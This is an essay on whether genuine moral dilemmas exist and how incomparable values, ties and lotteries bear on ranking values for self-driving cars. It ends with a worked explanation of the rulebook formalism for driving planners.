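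A more modest reply is to limit inheritance to what follows logically. The guard, not logic, prevents Sophie from saving both children, so under this limit her duty to save one no longer produces a duty not to save the other. The limit fits Williams's view that moral conflicts come from the facts and not from the norms themselves. In his example, Agamemnon must sacrifice his daughter or abandon the Greek expedition to Troy. Williams says that Agamemnon ought to further the expedition and ought to refrain from killing, and happens to be unable to do both, rather than that he both ought and ought not to kill her.

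Without the limit, Beirlaen's version of agglomeration would also lead to a ridiculous result. Sartre's student ought to stay with his mother, so by inheritance he ought to stay with her or burn down a barn. He also ought to fight. He can satisfy both requirements by fighting and burning down a barn, so by agglomeration he ought to satisfy both. But he cannot stay if he fights, so unlimited inheritance implies that he ought to burn down a barn. The last step depends on what the circumstances rule out, so the limited principle blocks it.

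The difficulty is that people often reason in just this way. If I ought to be at the hospital by noon and only the ten o'clock train will get me there, it seems I ought to catch that train, although logic alone does not connect the two. A defender needs some other account of why that inference is good. Neither argument refutes dilemmas outright, but together they show what someone must give up to believe in them.

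### Does guilt prove wrongdoing?

Williams and Marcus also argued from moral residue, the guilt or obligations that remain after someone has chosen. Sartre's student will feel guilty about his mother if he leaves, and about failing his brother and his country if he stays. The guilt seems appropriate in either case, and it is appropriate only for someone who has done wrong, so he does wrong whichever he chooses.

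McConnell and Earl Conee replied that this argument assumes what it is meant to prove. The student should certainly feel bad, but the feeling might be regret, which does not involve believing that he acted wrongly. The Stanford Encyclopedia gives the example of an army medic who has to amputate a soldier's leg with too little anaesthetic. She will intensely regret the pain she caused but rightly believe that she did nothing wrong. Insisting that the student should feel remorse, and not just regret, assumes that he did wrong.

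Another objection, from Philippa Foot's *Moral Dilemmas Revisited* (2002), is that feeling guilty does not imply being guilty. McConnell gives an example that supports her. A boy on a sled skids under a car and dies. The driver was within the speed limit, had the right of way and could not have seen him coming. He did nothing wrong, but he feels terrible guilt, and we would think it strange if he calmly announced that he had nothing to feel guilty about. If a blameless person can naturally feel this guilty, guilt is poor evidence that Sophie or the student acted wrongly.

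A duty to apologise or compensate is no better evidence of a genuine dilemma, because people can have such a duty even when theyacted rightly. Ross thought that someone who rightly breaks a minor promise to help a person in need should still make it up to the person he let down. A coach who rightly picks one player over another may still owe the disappointed player some encouragement. If a self-driving car crosses someone's lawn to avoid a cyclist, its owner or maker may well owe the householder for the damage, even though crossing the lawn was the right choice.

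Defenders have two serious answers. Shyam Nair, in another encyclopedia entry on dilemmas, observes that McConnell's reply assumes that guilt differs from other bad feelings only by including a belief that one has done wrong. If we could identify guilt another way, we might establish that Sophie's guilt is appropriate without first deciding whether she did wrong. Sinnott-Armstrong says that critics confuse overriding a requirement with cancelling it. A physical force still pushes when a stronger force opposes it, and an overridden requirement may similarly keep enough force to justify an apology.

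But the comparison with forces does not prove that dilemmas exist, because it applies just as well to Ross's minor promise, which is not a dilemma. Fives (2024) argues that Williams still needs to explain why anyone should regret failing to act on a defeated reason. In an earlier paper, Foot accepted that obligations can clash in one sense, as two social engagements can. Both sides can therefore agree that a defeated claim may leave a residue, but the residue argument does not show that a person who acts against that claim acts wrongly, all things considered.

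### How opponents explain the conflict

Anyone who denies that genuine dilemmas exist needs to explain why they seem to. Ross did so by distinguishing prima facie duties from duties all things considered. A prima facie duty is a moral consideration in favour of an act, which settles what to do if nothing outweighs it. For example, a woman on her way to meet a friend for lunch sees somebody drowning. She has a prima facie duty to keep her promise to her friend and another to rescue the swimmer, but her only duty all things considered is to attempt the rescue.

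Ross denied that there are genuine moral dilemmas, but he also denied that norms come in a fixed order. He thought that any prima facie duty could give way in some circumstances, and he had no formula for deciding which. Someone who wants to program a fixed order of values into a car can therefore use only part of his view. His distinction between prima facie and actual duties doesn't prove that every conflict has an answer. McConnell, who also denies that there are genuine dilemmas, says that the distinction presupposes that there is an answer.

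Hare (1978), in *Moral Conflicts*, introduces a more elaborate theory with a notice outside a Yorkshire church: "If you have conflicting duties, one of them isn't your duty." He thinks this is roughly right but too quick. He divides moral thinking into two levels. At the intuitive level, people follow simple principles they have learned, such as keeping promises and not lying. They need these principles because they are often in a hurry and are good at inventing excuses for themselves. He compares a person without them to a driver who decides afresh at every moment how to use the steering wheel and the brake.

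Simple principles are bound to conflict, and then people need the critical level, where they consider every detail of the case and look for a judgment they could accept in any affected person's position. Hare thinks this leads to the act that is best overall for everyone affected, which makes critical thinking utilitarian. An "archangel" with unlimited knowledge and no selfishness would use only critical thinking. Human beings use it when they can, both to resolve conflicts and to choose the principles they will follow the rest of the time.

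This explains why people feel guilty about acts they are sure are right. Hare imagines smuggling a woman out of East Germany in his luggage and lying to the border guards. He ought to lie, but he would feel guilty, and he would be a worse man if he felt no guilt, because his upbringing has rightly made lying hard for him. He says much the same about the naval commander in the film *The Cruel Sea*, who drops depth charges on a submarine to keep it from escaping and sinking more ships, knowing that they will kill shipwrecked sailors in the water. We would think less of the commander if he felt no anguish, even if we agreed with his decision.

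Hare explains these feelings well, but he treats them as useful rather than correct. Someone who believes that the commander owes something to the men he killed will not be satisfied to hear that his anguish shows a good upbringing. The theory also depends on Hare's claim that critical thinking leads to utilitarianism, which many philosophers reject. And even the archangel would have no reason to choose one of Sophie's children over the other if their deaths were equally bad for everyone.

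Most opponents of genuine dilemmas say that the duty in symmetrical cases is disjunctive, a duty to do one thing or the other. Sophie ought to save her son or her daughter, O(A or B), and has no separate all-things-considered duty to save each. She can fulfil that duty, so no contradiction follows. Alan Donagan defended this view, and Brink later did too. It is intuitive in many ordinary cases. If a swimmer can reach only one of two drowning people, hardly anyone would say that she does wrong whichever she saves.

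The disjunctive answer is less natural when every option is forbidden. In *Two types of moral dilemmas*, Vallentyne (1989) distinguishes obligation dilemmas, in which more than one act is obligatory, from prohibition dilemmas, in which no available act is permissible. He thinks the case against prohibition dilemmas is much weaker, and the argument from inheritance helps to show why. With only two options, forbidding one amounts to requiring the other, so the contradiction returns. But Sophie has three options, since she can name her son, name her daughter, or refuse. Forbidding one requires only that she take one of the other two, and without agglomeration no contradiction follows from forbidding all three.

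This leaves the moral question of whether anything could forbid all three. Rajczi (2002), in *The Moral Theory Behind Moral Dilemmas*, thinks much of the dispute depends on whether there can be an absolute prohibition on allowing something to happen. Most people who believe in absolute prohibitions apply them only to what a person freely does, such as murder or torture. A person can usually avoid breaking any of them by doing nothing. Sophie could refuse to name a child, and the guard alone would be the murderer. She has no permissible option only if letting both children die is absolutely forbidden too. It is less clear what doing nothing would mean for a moving car. If the car in the tunnel case holds its course, it runs over the child, much as Foot's tram driver would run over the five men by leaving the tram on its track.

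Donagan believed that moral rules hold absolutely once we include their unstated conditions, and that they never trap an innocent person. He allowed an exception for people who create their own dilemmas. A man who knowingly makes two incompatible promises, for example, must break one of them through his own fault. Thomas Hill objects that morality should tell even a guilty person how to act rightly from now on. Many of the hardest choices on the road could have a similar origin. If a company lets its cars drive too fast past a school, and one of them can then avoid hitting one child only by hitting another, Donagan could say that the company created the dilemma when it chose the speed.

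McConnell also has a positive argument against dilemmas. People in terrible conflicts ask for advice and later wonder whether they did the right thing. He thinks this makes sense only if there is a right answer. Defenders of dilemmas can reply that nobody knows in advance whether a conflict is a genuine dilemma, so it is always worth asking. McConnell answers that if we must treat every conflict as solvable, we have no grounds for believing that some are not. That conclusion is too strong, because we might have general reasons to expect a few unsolvable conflicts without being able to identify them. Even someone who believed that all her options were wrong might want advice about which was least bad.

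### Marcus on consistent rules

Marcus thought that philosophers feared dilemmas because they wrongly took them as evidence of inconsistent rules. She defined a set of rules as consistent if there is some possible world in which people can obey all of them in all circumstances (quoted in McConnell 1988, *Interpersonal Moral Conflicts*). "Never cross a solid line" and "never block the road" are consistent in this sense, because we can imagine a world in which no van ever breaks down. Williams's example of a man who thinks that he ought to avoid all blood sports and also ought to go foxhunting would fail this test, because there is no possible world in which he could do both.

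Consistency in this sense is easy to achieve, and it does not help someone who is already in a conflict. McConnell gives the example of a defence lawyer who must keep her client's secrets and must also tell the court if he lies under oath. She could always fulfil both duties in a possible world where clients never commit perjury, but in the actual world some do. McConnell thinks opponents of dilemmas really want guidance from a moral theory, and a theory that requires two incompatible acts does not provide it.

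According to Greenspan, Marcus also held that a moral code whose principles can conflict can still guide action if it includes a second-order principle that directs people to avoid those conflicts. For example, a person can avoid promising to be in two places at the same time, a hospital can hire another doctor, and a city can ban parking beside a school so that children don't run out from behind parked vehicles. Preventing conflicts is sensible whether or not genuine dilemmas exist, and on the road it probably does more good than any decision about whom to hit. But this principle would not have helped Sophie, because she could not have avoided the guard.

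Marcus's definition also does not block either formal argument, because a person may be unable to obey two rules here and now even if she could obey both in some other world. So Marcus, too, has to give up either agglomeration or "ought implies can", and either inheritance or deontic consistency. Her defence fits best with giving up deontic consistency. The Stanford Encyclopedia cites her for the point that "she ought to do A" and "she ought not to do A" are not strictly contradictory, since the contradictory of the first is "it is not the case that she ought to do A".

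### An unsettled dispute

Philosophers have not settled the question, and more logic probably won't settle it. As McConnell says, the two sides disagree about what makes a moral theory good. Opponents of dilemmas think a theory is defective if it leaves people with no right option, while defenders think a theory that always provides one is out of touch with moral life. The opponents are right that guilt does not prove wrongdoing. But they have not shown that dilemmas are impossible, because defenders can restrict agglomeration and inheritance in ways that are reasonable but have drawbacks. The best candidate for a genuine dilemma remains a symmetrical case in which every option involves doing something terrible to an innocent person.

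The two sides often give carmakers the same practical advice. If two options are equally bad, both sides can accept that the car should take one of them and that the company may owe the victim an explanation and compensation. The philosopher Michael Walzer even thinks that a politician in a genuine dilemma can have an answer about what to do. In his view, if only torture will reveal where a bomb is, she should order it for the good of the community, but she still does wrong by ordering it. The Stanford Encyclopedia calls this combination strange, and it is hard to see how both requirements can stand, all things considered, if she ought to follow one of them.

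Lisa Tessman makes sense of this by distinguishing requirements whose violation some other good can make up for from those whose violation nothing can. If someone breaks a promise to meet a friend for lunch in order to save a life, the friend has little to complain about. But if a car kills one person to spare five, saving the five does not make up for the death to the person who died. On Tessman's view, a value standard could correctly direct the car to do this and the company would still have wronged the victim. Ross and Hare would say that the company owed the victim's family a great deal but had wronged nobody.

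## What would a value standard have to do, and can values always be compared?

A car in a normative conflict has to do something, whether or not genuine dilemmas exist. A value standard can settle what the car does only if it meets four conditions. It must allow every pair of options the car might face to be compared. The comparisons must never run in a circle. The car must be able to apply the standard using what its sensors can detect. Finally, the people who write it must be able to justify its order to those who bear the results. This last condition is needed because a rule to always take the leftmost path would meet the other three.

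### How a sensible rule can run in a circle

Choosing the option that wins on most values can fail to produce a winner, even though the rule sounds fair and needs no weights. Suppose a van blocks the lane, the oncoming lane is empty, and the car can wait, squeeze past inside its own lane, or cross the solid line. Crossing is safest because it leaves plenty of room, waiting carries some risk of a collision from behind, and squeezing is riskiest because someone may open the van's door. Waiting breaks no rule, squeezing breaks a minor rule about clearance, and crossing breaks the more serious rule about the line. Squeezing is quickest and waiting is slowest. Crossing therefore beats waiting on safety and speed, waiting beats squeezing on safety and legality, and squeezing beats crossing on legality and speed.

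| Value | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety | Cross | Wait | Squeeze |
| Law | Wait | Squeeze | Cross |
| Speed | Squeeze | Cross | Wait |

Waiting beats squeezing on safety and law. Squeezing beats crossing on law and speed. But crossing beats waiting on safety and speed, so every option loses to another. A planner that compared them two at a time would pick whichever it considered last. If it started with waiting and squeezing, waiting would win and then lose to crossing. Since planners repeat their calculations many times a second, the car might start to cross, drop back, and then try to squeeze. Majority votes can form the same cycle, as the Marquis de Condorcet showed in the eighteenth century.

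Strict rankings and weightings avoid the problem. Crossing wins under a strict ranking that puts safety first, and waiting wins under one that puts law first. A weighting gives each option a number, and comparing options by number can't produce a circle. If there are finitely many options and no circle, at least one option is unbeaten. You can find one by starting with any option and repeatedly moving to one that beats it. You can never return to an option you have left, so you eventually reach one that nothing beats.

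Several options may be unbeaten, though, if the standard does not compare them with one another. Such gaps matter only among the unbeaten options. If a third option beats two bad ones, the standard does not need to rank those two.

A car's sensors are too limited for some attractive standards, such as "Spare whoever is not to blame", which requires facts that no camera can supply in time. Laitinen and Sahlgren (2023) point out in *Incommensurability, Incomparability, and Robotic Choices* that even a quantity the car measures well may be a poor guide to value. Passing a cyclist with a metre to spare is much better than passing with half a metre, but four metres is hardly better than three and a half. Other values have thresholds. A car that blocks an ambulance by one metre blocks it as completely as a car that blocks it by two. Engineers can build diminishing benefits and thresholds into a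 score, but somebody has to make the value judgments behind them.

### Nagel's doubt about any general ranking

The philosopher Thomas Nagel thought the problem went deeper than measurement. *The Fragmentation of Value* (1977) describes a mismatch between the many kinds of value and the single decision a person must make. As Rajczi summarises the view, utility, justice, and ideals of human achievement are separate sources of moral value, and none reduces to another. Suppose a car passes close to a cyclist so that a full bus behind it can get through. This saves the passengers time, but the cyclist may object that they have no right to put her at risk for it. Adding ten passengers would strengthen the case for passing, but it is not clear that it would do anything to answer her objection.

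In the conflicts that interest Nagel, someone may know the facts and all the pros and cons and still be unable to combine them into a single judgment. She cannot even judge that the pros and cons balance exactly, because only comparable quantities can balance.

Like Ross, he thought that an absolute ranking of values was unlikely to be correct, since enough of a lesser value will outweigh a little of a greater one. But he also rejected general systems of priorities that reduce values to a common denominator, which counts against weighting too. He relied instead on what Aristotle called practical wisdom, the ability to judge particular cases well without deriving the answer from general principles. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Value Pluralism* (2006) says that this ability seems mysterious without an explanation of how it works. Carmakers have a further problem, because they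 must set the car's behaviour before the particular case arises. They could train a planner on the choices of good drivers, and it might reproduce some of their judgment, but the company would then have no stated order of values to defend when something went wrong.

Values of different kinds can still be comparable. Two things are incommensurable if no common unit measures both, but one may still rank above the other. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* (2007) gives the example of a square's diagonal and side. The ancient Greeks could see that the diagonal was longer, although no unit fits a whole number of times into both. Similarly, when one value always "trumps" another, as the philosopher James Griffin puts it, there is no exchange rate between them, but it is always clear which comes first.

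### The small-improvement argument

Many philosophers call two options incomparable when neither is better and they are not equally good either. Their main argument for thinking that such options exist works by making one of them slightly better. Censi and colleagues left squeezing past the van and crossing the line unranked, so these will serve as an example. Let S be squeezing, let C be crossing, and let C+ be a slightly better way of crossing that saves the passengers two seconds. The argument, in the form that Ruth Chang gives it in *Hard Choices* (2017), runs as follows:

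1. Neither S nor C is better than the other.
2. C+ is better than C.
3. C+ is not better than S.
4. If S and C were equally good, anything better than C would also be better than S. C+ would then be better than S, which contradicts line 3.
5. So neither S nor C is better, and they are not equally good.

The argument depends mostly on line 3. A difference of two seconds seems too small to settle the choice between passing dangerously close and breaking the law. But anyone who thinks S and C are exactly equal must accept that two seconds would settle it, and so would a hundredth of a second.

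A planner that scores each path with a single number cannot represent this judgment, because two numbers are either equal or one is larger. If squeezing and crossing each carry a penalty of 40 points, the planner will choose a crossing with a penalty of 39.9 over squeezing. Laitinen and Sahlgren suspect that most work in robotics and machine learning assumes that when two things are comparable, either one is better or they are equal. If the small-improvement argument is sound, some of the precision in a planner's scores is false.

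### Options on a par

Chang accepts the argument but denies that it proves incomparability. She begins from the claim that every comparison needs a "covering consideration", the respect in which one thing is supposed to be better than another. We can ask whether crossing is better than squeezing in safety, or as a piece of driving overall, but it makes no sense to ask whether the number four is tastier than fried eggs. In *Putting Together Morality and Well-Being*, Chang argues that there may be unnamed values that combine unlike values. "Good driving" could be a rough name for one of these, but an engineer would still not know from the name how much safety and legality each contribute to it.

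Chang's best-known example concerns Mozart and Michelangelo, neither of whom seems more creative than the other. She imagines a terrible composer, Talentlessi, who is plainly less creative than Michelangelo, so composers and sculptors must be comparable in creativity. The same reasoning applies to the van. Crossing the line on a blind bend is clearly worse than squeezing past. If the view ahead grew one metre at a time until the road was open, it would be odd if one extra metre suddenly made the two options impossible to compare. So crossing on an open road must still be comparable with squeezing past, even if neither is better and they are not equal. Chang calls such options "on a par", meaning that they differ in value but the difference favours neither.

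This step-by-step reasoning resembles the ancient puzzle of the heap, in which removing one grain never seems to stop a heap from being a heap, although removing them all does. In *The Possibility of Parity*, Chang (2002) admits the resemblance and uses the last part of her argument to try to show that it is harmless.

Parity creates a problem for software. C+ is on a par with S, and S is on a par with C, but C+ is better than C. A planner that treated options on a par as interchangeable could swap C+ for S and then S for C, leaving the car on a worse path than the one it started on. Engineers could prevent this by making the planner keep its chosen path until a better one appears.

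Chang's remedy is for people to commit themselves to one of the options, which she thinks gives them a new reason to prefer it. Laitinen and Sahlgren reply that robots cannot do this because they have no will, and that designers cannot do it for them. If designers program a robot always to prefer one option to another on a par with it, the robot will not recognise the choice as hard. It may still face another hard choice when it meets a slightly improved version of the rejected option.

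In *Human in the Loop!*, Chang proposes that machines should learn to recognise hard choices and refer them to people. She thinks a machine may flip a coin when it faces uncertainty, incomparability or vagueness, but not when the options are on a par. Cherwell's *Ruth Chang* (2026) presents the danger as one of scale, since a forced ranking distorts value and a machine may act on that distortion many times. Chang's proposal could work when a car is waiting behind a van and can ask a passenger or a remote operator what to do, but not half a second before a collision. However, her objection to coin-flipping concerns how the options themselves compare, which she distinguishes from outside considerations such as saving time. That seems to leave room for an arbitrary choice when there is no time to ask anyone.

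### Is it only ignorance or vagueness?

Some philosophers think that one of the two options is in fact better, or that they are equal, and that we just can't tell. Much about driving supports this view. If crash records showed that squeezing past vans injured five times as many people as crossing empty lanes, few people would still think the two were on a par.

Chang answers with a case in which ignorance seems impossible. You taste a lemon sorbet and a slice of apple pie, and neither tastes better to you. Somebody adds whipped cream to the pie, which improves it, but you still don't prefer it to the sorbet. You are the authority on what tastes good to you, so you aren't missing any fact about which tastes better. The argument is convincing for matters of taste, but nobody has that kind of authority over whether a car should cross a solid line.

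For cases like that, Chang argues that we need only be certain enough to act, as when you are confident that you turned off the kitchen lights and don't go back to check. In her view, people can be just as confident that neither of two options is better and that they are not equally good. But she concedes that this confidence is harder to reach when more is at stake, so her reply is weakest when lives depend on the choice.

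John Broome offers another explanation, that "better than" is vague. If every possible way of crossing were lined up from quickest to slowest, the quickest would clearly be better than squeezing and the slowest clearly worse. Somewhere in between, he thinks, it is neither true nor false that crossing is better, just as it may be neither true nor false that a man with thinning hair is bald. His argument depends on a "collapsing principle", under which *x* is better than *y* if it is false that *y* is better than *x* but not false that *x* is better than *y*. The Stanford Encyclopedia reports that philosophers have found many counterexamples to this principle. Others defend Broome's conclusion more simply, arguing that everyone already accepts that words such as "better" are vague, so there is no need to invent a fourth relation.

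If Broome is right, regulators can draw a line anywhere within the vague zone, much as legislators choose an age at which people become adults. Chang thinks this misses what makes hard choices hard. She may be right about choosing a career, but it is hard to see what anyone would lose if a regulator decided which way cars should pass a van. Even if there is a hidden right answer, designers who don't know it still have to choose. On any of these views, a complete standard will contain some priorities that people chose rather than discovered.

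### Can a reason change sides?

Jonathan Dancy's objection to a fixed order applies whether or not values can be compared. He defends two views, "holism" and "particularism", and Donnan (2008) quotes their definitions from Dancy's 2004 book. Holism is the view that something that counts in favour of one act may count for nothing, or even against the act, in a different situation. Particularism is the view that moral thought does not depend on having a suitable supply of moral principles. Levine, in *Jonathan Dancy's particularism*, quotes Dancy's claim that a change of context can reverse the practical effect of any consideration.

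A driving action that is good in one situation may not be good in another. Braking hard usually makes a car safer, but it may cause a crash if a lorry is close behind. Staying in the marked lane is usually right, but not when a road worker is waving traffic onto the other side. Getting a passenger to her destination quickly is normally good, but not if she is on her way to rob a bank.

This goes further than Ross's objection to fixed rankings. Ross thought that a promise might matter more in one case than in another, but that breaking it always counted against an act. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism* calls a principle of this kind "contributory", as opposed to an absolute principle, which makes every act that breaks it wrong overall. Dancy rejects contributory principles too. If he is right, a fixed order of values will sometimes count a value in favor of an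 act when it should count against it, or the reverse, and adjusting the weights won't correct that.

Generalists, who think that morality depends on principles, can reply by writing the exceptions into the principle. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism* gives the example of replacing "killing is wrong" with "killing is wrong except in self-defence". Likewise, a car's rule could be to stay in its lane unless a road worker directs it elsewhere. Particularists will answer that the list of exceptions has no end.

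A better reply is that the features that count for an action in one case and against it in another are usually means to something else. Braking matters because it prevents injuries, and preventing injuries still matters just as much when braking would cause one. It is much harder to think of a case where reducing the danger to an innocent person would count against a manoeuvre. Dancy's objection is therefore strong against an order of driving rules but weaker against one that puts human safety first.

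No carmaker could fully satisfy a particularist either. A learned planner may have no explicit principles, but it still applies the same parameters on every street. Its designers can more usefully ask how often a general rule goes wrong where the car will drive. They can reduce unexpected errors by limiting where it drives and revising the rule when they find a new exception.

### Ties, lotteries and default rules

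Holism does not help in symmetrical cases such as Sophie's, where exactly the same considerations apply on both sides. Similarly, a car might be able to avoid only one of two pedestrians, one ahead and one to the side, with nothing else to distinguish them, and the value of life would give no reason to spare one rather than the other.

The danger is that the software will choose anyway. When two options tie on the highest value, a strict ranking decides by the next value on which they differ, so one pedestrian might die because the path that would have spared him crossed a solid line. Under a weighting, the choice could depend on a scratch on the car's door. Formally, a standard should work this way when two options are equal on everything more important. But many people would say that a scratch is no reason at all to kill one person and not the other, much as two seconds seemed too little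 to decide between squeezing and crossing. A designer who agrees should stop the ranking when equal numbers of lives are at stake on each side, and use a separate rule for the tie.

One such rule is a lottery, in which the car generates a random number to give each pedestrian an equal chance. Most philosophers, including Chang, think that a person may pick arbitrarily between equally good options. Nagel agrees that it does not matter which course you take when the two are evenly balanced, but he thinks that when there are decisive reasons for each, an arbitrary choice means acting against some reasons without being able to claim that anything outweighed them. In that case a lottery may be the fairest way to choose, but the person who loses still has a complaint.

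Lotteries also make a car harder to predict, both for engineers testing it and for people trying to get out of its way. A default rule, such as braking in lane, avoids this. It also doesn't require the car to judge who people are, and it usually leaves the tyres more grip for braking than a swerve would. Suppose, with invented numbers, that braking in lane gives the pedestrian ahead a 40% chance of dying, while swerving gives a pedestrian to the side a 60% chance. Tossing a coin between the two would make the overall chance of a death 50%, so people who did not know where they would be standing would all have reason to prefer the default. The options in this example are not tied, however, because braking is less dangerous. Exact ties are probably less common on real roads than in philosophical examples, since swerving usually reduces braking.

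Defaults can still be unfair. If one neighbourhood has few crosswalks, its residents will be in the roadway more often and will bear more of the risk from a rule that cars brake in lane. A default for ties also becomes a bad rule if engineers apply it to cases that aren't ties. For example, if there are five people ahead and nobody on the hard shoulder, the car should steer onto the shoulder if it can do so safely.

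Some of these choices may need a fair procedure as well as a better ranking. Herlitz argues in *Incommensurability and healthcare priority setting* that accepting incommensurability can help combine moral criteria with decision procedures. For cars, a ranking could eliminate the clearly worse options, and a regulator could consult the public about how to choose among the rest. The consultation would have to happen before the cars were on the road.

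### Choosing an act and wronging someone

Even if the standard picks an option for good reasons and with no tie, the car's makers may still wrong someone by following it. In their chapter *Moral Dilemmas*, Joanna Demaree-Cotton and Guy Kahane describe a soldier who has to leave injured civilians to die because helping them would endanger his fellow soldiers and break direct orders. He may be sure that he is doing the right thing, but Demaree-Cotton and Kahane still call this a genuine dilemma because there are strong moral reasons against each option and it is appropriate for him to feel torn.

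They use "genuine dilemma" in a wider sense than the strict philosophical one, and they call a situation in which every option is wrong an "ultimate" dilemma. The soldier's case therefore shows that a moral conflict can remain even when someone knows what to do, but not that anyone can be bound to do wrong.

They also explain how a ranking could coexist with an ultimate dilemma. Someone can prefer Annie to Beth and still think that both are bad people. In the same way, a person may judge that one option is better than another and that both are wrong. A ranking puts the options in order but does not establish which of them are wrong, so even the best option might be wrong.

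Some ordinary people seem to think this way. Demaree-Cotton and Kahane cite an experiment in which some participants judged both options in a sacrificial dilemma to be wrong when the available answers let them say so. This is evidence that the combination makes sense to people, but it cannot establish that they are right.

Even someone who believes in only one basic value can recognise that the best choice involves a loss. The philosopher Thomas Hurka imagines giving ten units of pleasure to one person when you could have given five to another. You chose correctly, but you can reasonably regret that the second person got nothing. The Stanford Encyclopedia replies that this is not a moral loss if only the total amount of pleasure matters morally. By that standard, being hit by a self-driving car is a misfortune for the victim but not a moral loss. But if she also had a claim of her own against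 being hit, the good done for others may justify the manoeuvre and still leave her claim unmet.

### Who owes the victim an answer?

When a human driver makes a terrible choice, it is usually clear who should feel regret and apologise. A self-driving car cannot do either. But Demaree-Cotton and Kahane point out that a choice between innocent lives is a dilemma even if the person making it is too heartless or traumatised to feel any conflict. The moral reasons do not depend on the feeling, so replacing the driver with software does not remove whatever the victim is owed. Some person or institution has to provide it.

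The designers are the obvious candidates, because they fixed the order of values and had time to think about it. But Laitinen and Sahlgren doubt that designers have the authority to make these decisions for everyone else. They compare designers to the builders of a faulty voting machine, who have power over the result but have pre-empted a choice that belonged to the citizens. If they are right, a company that imposes its own ranking without consulting anyone may owe the victim an explanation for doing so, as well as for the injury.

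The company operating a robotaxi service decides where the cars run, how fast they go and when to withdraw them. It earns money from the trips and can pay compensation more easily than an individual engineer, so it is usually the best candidate to apologise and pay, even if another firm wrote the software. The owner of a private car has less to answer for if she could not alter its priorities. She would have more to answer for if the manufacturer let her choose a setting that protected her at the expense of pedestrians. Laitinen and Sahlgren suggest that the other people whose lives a car affects should perhaps have a say too, which is a good reason not to leave such a setting entirely to her.

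If the state makes one ranking compulsory, the company's position is more like that of the soldier under orders. It can still be at fault for bad sensors or careless maintenance. But if the car works perfectly and kills someone by following the required ranking, the decision to expose that person to the risk was largely a public one. The government should then be prepared to defend the ranking to the victim's family, and it has a strong reason to ensure that they receive compensation without having to prove negligence.

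## How is a ranking of values built into a driving system?

Before a government can require or defend a ranking of values, someone has to write it in a form that a car's planning software can apply. "Safety first, then the law, then comfort" is too vague because it doesn't specify what counts as a breach, how bad each breach is, or what to do when every option breaks the top rule. Censi and colleagues designed the rulebook to fill these gaps. Three of them, Tichakorn Wongpiromsarn, Konstantin Slutsky and Emilio Frazzoli, have developed it since. Their latest version appeared in *IEEE Transactions on Robotics* in February 2026, and Iowa State University's *For autonomous robots, not all rules are equal* explains it in plain language.

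### Rules as scores

In a rulebook, a rule is a function that gives every possible outcome a score of zero or more. Zero means full compliance, and a higher score means a worse violation. An outcome includes the movements of everyone on the scene, so a rule can score what happens to a cyclist as well as what the car does.

How a rule is scored matters most when the car has to break it. Censi and colleagues give the example of a 45 km/h speed limit. If the rule scores 0 for staying below the limit and 1 for exceeding it, a car that has to speed up briefly gets the same score whether or not it slows down again. If the score instead counts the seconds above the limit, slowing down sooner keeps the penalty smaller. Multiplying those seconds by the highest excess speed also penalizes going faster than necessary.

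One proposal is to score collisions with people by the kinetic energy transferred to their bodies. Energy rises with the square of speed, so braking greatly improves the score even when the car cannot avoid hitting someone. The formula is meant only as a simple illustration. Taken literally, it would count hitting a 15 kg toddler as about a fifth as bad as hitting a 75 kg adult at the same speed, because a car transfers less energy to a lighter body. A badly chosen formula can therefore give the wrong answer even when the right rule is at the top of the order.

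A rulebook is a finite set of rules ranked by a "preorder". Given any two rules, one may rank above the other, they may rank equally, or the preorder may not compare them. If avoiding collisions ranks above lane-keeping, and lane-keeping ranks above comfort, then avoiding collisions must also rank above comfort.

The order of the rules then determines the order of the outcomes. Outcome *x* is at least as good as outcome *y* if, for every rule on which *x* does worse, there is a higher rule on which *x* does better. Writing r(x) for the score of *x* on rule *r*:

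for every r with r(x) > r(y), there is a higher rule r′ with r′(x) < r′(y)

If the rules form a single line from top to bottom, this is a strict ranking.

Censi and colleagues prove that these comparisons never form a cycle. If a rulebook leaves safety, law and speed unranked, then waiting behind the van, squeezing past it and crossing the line no longer beat one another in turn. Each option does worse than each of the others on some rule, and no higher rule makes up for it, so none is beaten and the car needs more priorities before it can choose.

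### The blocked lane, worked through

The slower version of the blocked-lane example needs four rules. Censi and colleagues score three of them as 0 or 1 to keep it simple, though a real planner would use finer scores.

| Rule | *a*: stop behind | *b*: squeeze past in lane | *c*: cross the line | *d*: cross by a longer route |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blockage | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Clearance | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
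| Lane-keeping | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Path length | shortest | second | third | longest |

The first rulebook ranks blockage highest and path length lowest, with clearance and lane-keeping in between but not ranked against each other. Path *b* is better than *a* because it does better on blockage and worse only on length, which ranks lower. Paths *c* and *d* are also better than *a*, since they do better on blockage and worse only on lane-keeping and length. Paths *c* and *d* tie on everything except length, where *c* does better, so *c* is better than *d*.

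Paths *b* and *c* are incomparable under the rulebook. Path *b* does worse on clearance and *c* does worse on lane-keeping. Only a better result on a higher rule could make up for either shortcoming, and the only higher rule is blockage, on which the two paths tie. For the same reasons, *b* and *d* are incomparable. The small-improvement argument relies on the same pattern, since *c* is better than *d* but neither *c* nor *d* is better or worse than *b*.

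Somebody has to rank the two middle rules to settle the choice. If lane-keeping ranks above clearance, the order of the paths is *b*, *c*, *d*, *a*, and the car squeezes past. If clearance ranks higher, the order is *c*, *d*, *b*, *a*, and the car crosses the line. Censi and colleagues ran both versions through nuTonomy's planner, measuring clearance in finer steps, and the planned paths differed in this way.

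Path *a* comes last in both orders because both rank the blockage rule first. A real rulebook would need to rank rules about collisions above that one. Given what happened in Atlanta and Austin, it would also need a rule about stopped school buses.

### Who fills in the gaps?

A partial ranking lets different people add to a rulebook at different times. Censi and colleagues define three operations that preserve every "better than" judgment already in the rulebook.

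The first, priority refinement, ranks one rule above another when the two had no order between them. Ranking clearance above lane-keeping settled the choice between *b* and *c*, and *c* remained preferable to *d*.

Rule aggregation merges rules of equal rank into one, for instance by adding their scores with weights. Suppose clearance and lane-keeping have equal rank, *b* passes 30 cm too close to the van, and *c* goes 80 cm over the line. Until someone merges the rules, they cannot be traded off against each other, so neither path is better. If each centimetre counts the same, *b* is better, with 30 penalty points to 80 for *c*. If a centimetre of clearance counts three times as much, *b* gets 90 points and *c* is better. When Censi and colleagues merged a penalty for changing lanes close to a junction with one for turning sharply, the planned path likewise depended on the weight they gave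 to turning. Rulebooks therefore still contain weights, but only between rules of equal rank.

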